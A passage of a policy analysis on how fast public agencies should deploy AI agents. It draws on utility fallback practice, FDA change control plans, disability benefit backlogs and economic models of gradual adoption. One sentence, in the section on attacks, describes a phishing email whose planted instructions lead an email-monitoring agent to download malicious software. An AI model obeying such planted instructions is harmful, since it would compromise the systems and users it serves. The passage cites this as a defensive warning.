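Restoring an agent's earlier software does not reverse the physical effects of its mistakes. Suppose a town's tank holds 6,000 cubic metres of water and the town uses 500 an hour. Overnight, a faulty sensor shows that the tank is full, so the agent keeps the pumps off for eight hours and the tank loses 4,000 cubic metres. Engineers can restore the old software in minutes, but if the pumps deliver 600 cubic metres an hour, the tank gains only 100 an hour and takes 40 hours to refill. If the agent had instead added too much of a chemical to the water, some of it might already have reached people's taps.

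The old software also has to take over when the tank is nearly empty, a condition it may rarely have handled. Switching versions while the pumps are running could cause a second problem. CISA and its partners therefore want operators to define the limits of safe behaviour in advance and to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI exceeds them. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

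Manual control works only if the company has prepared for it. Staff need written procedures and regular practice, because people lose skills when a machine does the work for them. They also need a way to check the plant without the AI, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own eyes and ears. The supplier contract should let the company switch off AI features, and the company should ask whether the equipment can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

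A manual fallback also requires enough people. If a company has 40 pumping stations and someone must spend half an hour at each every four hours, it needs five operators on duty at all times, not counting travel. Covering a whole week with staff who work 40 hours takes 21 people. A company that has cut its team to eight because the AI runs the stations no longer has a manual fallback, even if its emergency plan includes one.

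### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Medical regulation gives an outside body the power to keep a product off the market. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are moderate-risk devices that reached the market after their manufacturers showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, which suits a metal hip implant better than software that improves with new data. A manufacturer normally has to apply again to make a significant change.

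A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a medical device without another application to FDA. U.S. law has allowed such plans for all kinds of medical devices since December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and FDA must authorise both. FDA may also require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

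FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and they must generally keep the device within its original purpose.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. It sets the results that the new version must achieve before release.
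- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests will reduce the risks.

In an example from the FDA, a device highlights possible cancers in images of a patient who has received an imaging drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided that its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag) stay above set levels. The manufacturer makes image processing 20% faster without losing accuracy, so it can release the update and record the change in its own files. If it wants to use the device with a different dose of the drug, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover changes to the dose.

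Each version must remain as safe and effective as the original, which prevents a slow decline. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version's sensitivity, a device that began by finding 95% of cancers might find only 85% after ten updates. For the same reason, a competitor that wants to show equivalence must compare its product with the version FDA authorised before any planned changes were made.

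Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. About 31 of the 43 reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a plan for notifying users. The researchers called the low use a "missed opportunity" and could not identify the cause. Perhaps many manufacturers do not expect to change their devices much, or find it hard to describe future changes precisely enough. FDA's guidance was also new, since the first final version came out in December 2024 and the current one in August 2025. The current version includes a flowchart to help manufacturers with these decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

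### Could a change plan cover a general-purpose agent?

A plan could probably cover an agent with one narrow job, but not a general-purpose agent. The manufacturer in FDA's example controls the retraining and knows what it wants to improve. A benefits office that buys a language model receives whatever the supplier releases next, and "a better model" is too vague to count as a specific change. A new version may read tenancy agreements more accurately but also suspend payments more readily, even if nobody planned that.

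The medical device also has a single task with two clear measures of success. A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can say in advance which results would show that it was still safe. The plan therefore has to apply to one use of the model, with fixed permissions. The table shows how the change-of-address agent might fit such a plan.

| Part of the plan | Cancer-imaging device | Change-of-address agent |
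|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining to work faster | Moving to the supplier's next model, with the same tools and permissions |
| Tests | Sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels | The full test suite, with no more wrongful suspensions than the original version |
| Risks | Missed cancers and false alarms | Stopped payments, letters to the wrong address, and how quickly staff would notice |
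| Needs a new decision | A different dose of the drug | Any new permission, database or type of claim |

With only a vague description of the change, the office cannot know what the supplier altered, so it should test everything the agent is allowed to do, including tasks the new model was not supposed to affect.

The FDA's experience does not yet show whether this would work. By June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. In March it gave "breakthrough" status to one such product for patients, made by RecovryAI, but that is not an authorisation. The Congressional Research Service also reports a suggestion that regulators treat generative AI more like a healthcare provider than a device. A hospital limits what a trainee doctor may do alone and widens those limits as she gains experience, without listing in advance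 how her knowledge may change. An office can do much the same with an agent's authority.

Many hospital agents would fall outside FDA's rules, because the law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. An agent that only books scans would probably need no authorisation, even though a wrongly cancelled scan could delay a cancer diagnosis by months.

### What a benefits or licensing agency can borrow

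| | Who decides | Evidence before use | How fast change can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, at each of two reviews | Realistic tests against enemy action; legal review | New reviews after a substantial change; waiver in an urgent need |
| Power and water | The operator, within existing safety rules | Tests that move from simulation to real equipment | No set limit, but only after testing |
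| Medical devices | FDA | Proof that the device is safe and effective | At once for planned changes that pass their tests; otherwise a new application |

Approval in advance would save a benefits office the most time. In the earlier example, testing and then reviewing each new model left only five of every 60 working days to use it. If reviewers approved a change plan once, the office would only need to run the 15-day test on each new model, leaving 45 days to use it. The reviewers would also see the pass marks before anyone knew the results, so managers could not lower the marks to approve a version they wanted.

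The hardest part to copy is a regulator like FDA, which works for neither the manufacturer nor the hospital. The independent reviewer under M-25-21 may work for the same agency that wants to use the system. A benefits office could give an audit body or another department the power to approve or reject its plan.

An office could follow the utilities in choosing a safe state before anything goes wrong. For a benefits office, this would usually mean continuing existing payments until a person has looked at the case. A licensing agency needs more than one rule. If its agent fails, it could extend a shopkeeper's existing licence for a month, but it should not issue a new licence to a gas fitter whose qualifications nobody has checked.

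CISA and its partners also advise logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from any user's. In a benefits office, this would stop an agent's mistake from looking like a clerk's typing error. But the office has no equivalent of the separate gauge that a water engineer can read. The tenancy agreement in the file may be the document that the agent misread, and even if the agent read it correctly, it will be out of date if the claimant has since moved. Staff may have to phone the claimant to get an independent check.

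The military argument for speed mostly does not apply to public services, because no rival gains an advantage if a benefits office tests its agent for another month. Fraud is a partial exception. Organised fraudsters also adapt, so an office may need to update its detection tools quickly, but it can do this without letting those tools stop payments. Ranking projects by speed, as Hegseth does, would be a poor choice for either kind of agency, because Robodebt, which launched within months, would have scored well.

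## When is it better to wait, and what does waiting cost?

If an agent would shorten the queue at a benefits office, testing it for another month also hurts people. Some claimants run out of money while they wait, and some die before the office decides their claim. The people harmed by the delay are harder to identify than those the agent wrongly refuses.

### The queue for disability benefits

On 30 September 2026, 911,000 first claims for US disability benefits were waiting for a decision, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*. A first decision took 185 days on average. Applicants who are denied can appeal, and an appeal that reached a hearing took another 266 days in the seven months to April, according to the Social Security Administration.

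Martin O'Malley, then the agency's commissioner, gave Congress an official estimate that about 30,000 people had died in 2023 with a claim or appeal pending (*Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, 2024). Many were presumably very ill, and a faster decision might not have saved them, but those who qualified would have had money for rent and treatment in their last months.

The Social Security Administration received about 2.1 million first claims in fiscal 2025, according to its *Workload and Outcome Measures*. If an AI agent shortened each decision by even one day, applicants would together wait about 5,800 fewer years on each year's claims.

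The Social Security Administration says that it decided first claims 40 days sooner in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2024 and that automation now handles 40% of calls to its national number (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). Its permanent staff fell from 56,645 to 48,430 over roughly the same period. This is some evidence that technology can make up for missing staff, but the figures don't separate the effect of automation from that of other changes.

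Whether the backlog has shrunk also depends on which dates and which queue are compared. The backlog of first claims was lower in September 2026 than in 2024, but it had grown by 58,000 since the agency's June update. Over the year to September, the number of people waiting for a hearing rose from about 281,000 to 358,000, so part of the queue may have moved from the first decision to the appeal.

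A queue can also shrink because people give up. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Chaos as 7,100 Sacked Workers Leave Disability Claims in Purgatory* describes interviews with 52 people from 32 nonprofit organisations. They said longer waits and more automated systems had led some applicants to abandon their claims. The interviews can't measure how often this happens. An office that wants to know whether its agent helps should count the people who leave without a decision as well as those still waiting.

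### Mistakes, missing staff and attackers

Staff working without agents already make many expensive mistakes. US federal agencies estimated $186 billion of improper payments in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. About $153 billion of this was overpayment and $10 billion underpayment. Improper payments made up an estimated 14.9% of spending on unemployment insurance and 11.6% on Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled.

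The total includes more than caseworker errors. Some payments may have been correct but lacked the documents to prove it, and some overpayments happen because a claimant reports a new job late. An agent could probably help with both by requesting documents sooner and checking wage records more often. USDA (2026) reports an error rate of 10.62% in food benefits, which the charity Feeding America blames on unintentional mistakes by state agencies with old technology and too few staff (Adcock, 2026, *Feeding America statement on the SNAP payment error rates release*).

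Overpayments hurt claimants too, because the government asks for the money back. Until March 2024, the Social Security Administration kept an overpaid person's entire monthly Social Security benefit if they did not respond to its demand for repayment. O'Malley described a man in Pittsburgh who had no running water and planned to pay his water bill once the agency stopped taking his whole cheque. An agent that caught overpayments within a month would prevent large debts from building up.

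Staff shortages strengthen the case for deploying agents quickly, because an office without enough caseworkers can't offer careful human decisions instead. But a shortage is partly a choice. O'Malley called the agency's low staffing "a self-inflicted wound" and asked Congress for money to hire. He also said that a tool suggested by an employee in Birmingham, Alabama, cut one step in processing online Medicare claims from seven minutes to seven seconds. He did not describe the tool as AI. An office should look for cheap improvements like this before it takes on the risks of an agent.

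The speed of attacks is another reason to deploy agents soon. If attackers now exploit weaknesses within hours, as Tony Burke says, a security team that needs days to confirm a weakness will often be too late. An agent could find and repair weaknesses through the night, but it would also give attackers a new target. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a phishing email could contain instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. A sensible compromise is to let a security agent disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, since staff can reconnect it in the morning, but to require a person's approval for any deletion.

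### What government trials have measured

The best-known government trials tested assistants, so they provide little evidence of what an agent would save. In June 2025, Britain's Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, who said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That August, the Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of its own Copilot trial. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on productivity. Users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without the tool, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

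Even if every caseworker saved 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, an office could handle only about 6% more cases, and claimants might not notice the difference. If a disability claim spends four of its six months waiting for a hospital to send records, faster drafting saves a few hours at most. An agent that reminded the hospital every week might save a month, so the office should find out where claims get stuck before it assumes that delaying deployment would hurt claimants.

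*Government may need to rethink its search area* (Bolton and Ainsley, 2026) argues that automating contact with citizens brings fewer improvements than departments expect and that back-office work is more promising. That would suit cautious officials, because many back-office tasks are also easier to undo. But this is the judgement of two consultants at Baringa, which advises government, and no government appears to have published a controlled trial of an agent that acts on claims by itself.

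### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines when it makes sense to delay a useful technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In its model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back and will continue to suffer the damage.

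Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and to about 8% after 20.

A sector should switch when this condition holds:

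extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × total loss from being stuck

At first, the right-hand side of the test is large for the most dangerous sectors, so they should wait. As disaster comes to seem less likely and the new technology improves, one sector after another passes the test, with the riskiest last. If every sector had switched on the first day and the disaster had then happened, many of them would have been unable to switch back.

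In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, which then costs them between one and five times their output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth advantage is 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's power, much as a more capable agent could do more harm with the same password. When the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement instead justifies wider use.

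A public agency shouldn't take the example's 40 years as its own timeline, because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so early users gain almost nothing. If it were 50% more productive from the start, the same formula in the slower-growing case would have about 12% of sectors switching at once, and full adoption would take about 29 years instead of 43. The case for adopting early would be stronger still for an agent that halved the wait for disability benefits.

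The order of adoption is more useful to an agency than the dates. It supports starting with address corrections and leaving suspensions until much later. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors choose when to adopt and makes the others wait until a set date. This helps because firms that don't pay for all the damage they cause adopt the technology too early. A public body can have the same incentive, as HMRC did when families bore most of the trouble from its Child Benefit checks.

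The argument for waiting depends mainly on the assumption that society learns about the danger over time, no matter how little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification and accept that early use might help people learn.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms show up only when real people use a tool, so a government that waits a year may know no more than when it started.

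His model has two periods, and the tool brings a benefit *b* in each. With probability *μ*, the tool is harmful and also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely the government is to discover the harm before the second. A factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second period counts.

Suppose the government can withdraw the tool completely. Full use in the first period brings *b* − *μd* on average and reveals whether the tool is harmful. If it is safe, which has a probability of 1 − *μ*, the government keeps it and gains *b* again. Full use is therefore worthwhile if

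*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0, or *μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

(The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the last denominator, but its derivation gives a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and *δ* of 0.9, a government that could not learn from using the tool would use it only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If it can learn from using the tool, it should accept a chance of up to 39%. At 35%, for instance, it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second.

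The answer changes if anything the government starts in the first period must continue in the second. The table gives the best amount of first-period use for the same benefit and damage.

| Chance that the tool is harmful | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use |
| 20% | Full use | 69% |
| 27% | Full use | 45% |
| 35% | Full use | None |
| 50% | None | None |

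In the 27% row, a cautious official would reject the tool if there were nothing to learn from using it. With learning included in the model, a substantial trial is the better choice even though it can't be undone, because what the government learns is worth more than the expected loss. At 20%, learning has the opposite effect, and an official who would otherwise have used the tool everywhere should deploy it less widely.

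Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests away from the public reveal the harm. An agency can do both. Shadow running is close to lab learning, but it can't show whether people would stop applying because they dislike dealing with an agent. Gans is probably right that finding harms like that requires some real use.

But the government in his model learns from use more easily than public bodies often do. Full use reveals any harm by the end of the model's first period, whereas Robodebt and Australia's unlawful payment cancellations both went on for years. More cases would not have helped an agency that wasn't looking at the results or wasn't willing to act on them. An office can rely on the argument for early use only if it audits cases nobody has complained about and has decided in advance what will make it stop.

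Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, use can't shrink once it has grown, and the organisation in charge is keener on the technology than society should be. They prove that a regulator who wants the best worst-case guarantee should cap how fast use may grow and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The organisation may go more slowly, perhaps because it has seen a problem that the regulator hasn't. For a benefits agent, an audit body might allow the caseload to double each quarter while error rates stay low, and freeze it otherwise. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports a hard quota on experimentation.

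### One more month of testing

An office can compare the harm from delay with the harm from error by counting the months that entitled people go without their benefit in each case. The following figures are invented.

Suppose an office receives 20,000 claims a month, 8,000 of them from people who qualify, and an agent would decide each claim six days sooner. For every month the office delays deploying the agent, 8,000 people each wait an extra fifth of a month for their payments, or 1,600 months in total. They eventually receive the missed payments, but they have to live without them in the meantime.

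To estimate the benefit of waiting, suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a serious fault that would make it wrongly refuse 5% of the people who qualify, or 400 people a month. Suppose also that another month of testing would have a 50% chance of finding the fault. If the agent went live with the fault, the harm would be 400 people a month × the months before the office notices × the months it takes to restore each person's benefit. The extra month of testing would avoid 5% of that harm on average (10% × 50%).

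| Months before the office notices | Months to restore each benefit | Months of income saved by testing | Months of income lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1,600 | Launch |
| 6 | 6 | 720 | 1,600 | Launch |
| 12 | 12 | 2,880 | 1,600 | Test |
| 24 | 36 | 17,280 | 1,600 | Test |

Waiting becomes the better choice when the first two columns multiply to 80, for example when noticing the fault and restoring payments each take about nine months. An office that audits every week and can restore a payment within days should launch, but one that would discover the fault as slowly as Michigan or Australia did should keep testing or, better still, spend the month improving its audits and appeals process.

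Testing also becomes less valuable the longer it goes on without finding a fault. In the third row, one month of testing that finds nothing reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5%. A second month would save only about 1,520 months of income, slightly less than it costs. In the last row, the office should test for four months. These figures make an open-ended delay hard to justify, even when errors are very hard to correct.

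Two other changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the agent saved only two days per claim, waiting would cost about 530 months of income, and another month of testing would be worthwhile in the second row too, so it matters that government trials have rarely shown how much sooner anyone gets a decision. Staff errors, by contrast, strengthen the case for launching. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 3% of the people who qualify and a sound agent would refuse only 1%, each month of delay means 160 extra wrongful refusals. In the third row, those refusals add up to 1,920 months of income, enough to make launching the better choice.

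The office may be able to launch part of the agent now, letting it approve claims but sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker. Most people who qualify would still get their money sooner, and the fault in the example would cause far fewer wrongful refusals. The agent might approve some people who don't qualify, so the office would need to limit how much it later reclaims from them.

### Who wants what pace

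The US budget office's memo M-25-21 directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" and to remove unnecessary requirements that hold it back. It also says that speed must not come at the public's expense, and it keeps safeguards for high-impact uses.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency because they think agents may behave unexpectedly. Their position differs from Vought's partly because he was writing about every kind of AI, while they were writing about agents. A department that quickly gave all its staff a drafting assistant would follow both. The two conflict over uses such as an agent that decides disability claims, which could save a great deal of waiting but is far from low-risk.

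Civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology want the safeguards in place first. Its analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that without them the government risks failed projects, wasted money and harm to the public. This suggests that safeguards can save money, and Robodebt supports his point, since the government had to repay most or all of what it collected. However, Anex-Ries was talking about risky tools already in use, and his argument doesn't show how long an agency should test a new one.

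Much of this disagreement is about facts that an agency could check. It can measure how many days an agent saves on a real claim, how often caseworkers make the same mistake, and how long staff take to find and reverse a planted error. It can also compare the faults that appeared in testing with those that appeared only in use, which would help settle Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman for that agent.

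Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same figures. The break-even example assumes that a month without income is equally bad whether the person is in a queue or has been wrongly refused. Many people think it is worse for the state to wrongly tell a disabled woman that she doesn't qualify than to keep her waiting just as long. For anyone who thinks it is more than about 2.2 times as bad, another month of testing is also justified in the second row of the table. Others may reply that someone who dies waiting has lost just as much as someone who dies during an appeal.

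People also disagree about how to weigh small gains for many against large losses for a few. In the example, 8,000 people a month would each get their money six days sooner, but if the agent is faulty, 400 might each lose a year's income until the office corrects its mistake. Those 400 would have no say in the decision and nowhere else to apply. An office might reasonably refuse to impose that risk on them even if launching would do more good than harm overall, but it should then explain its decision to the people in the queue and preferably add caseworkers.
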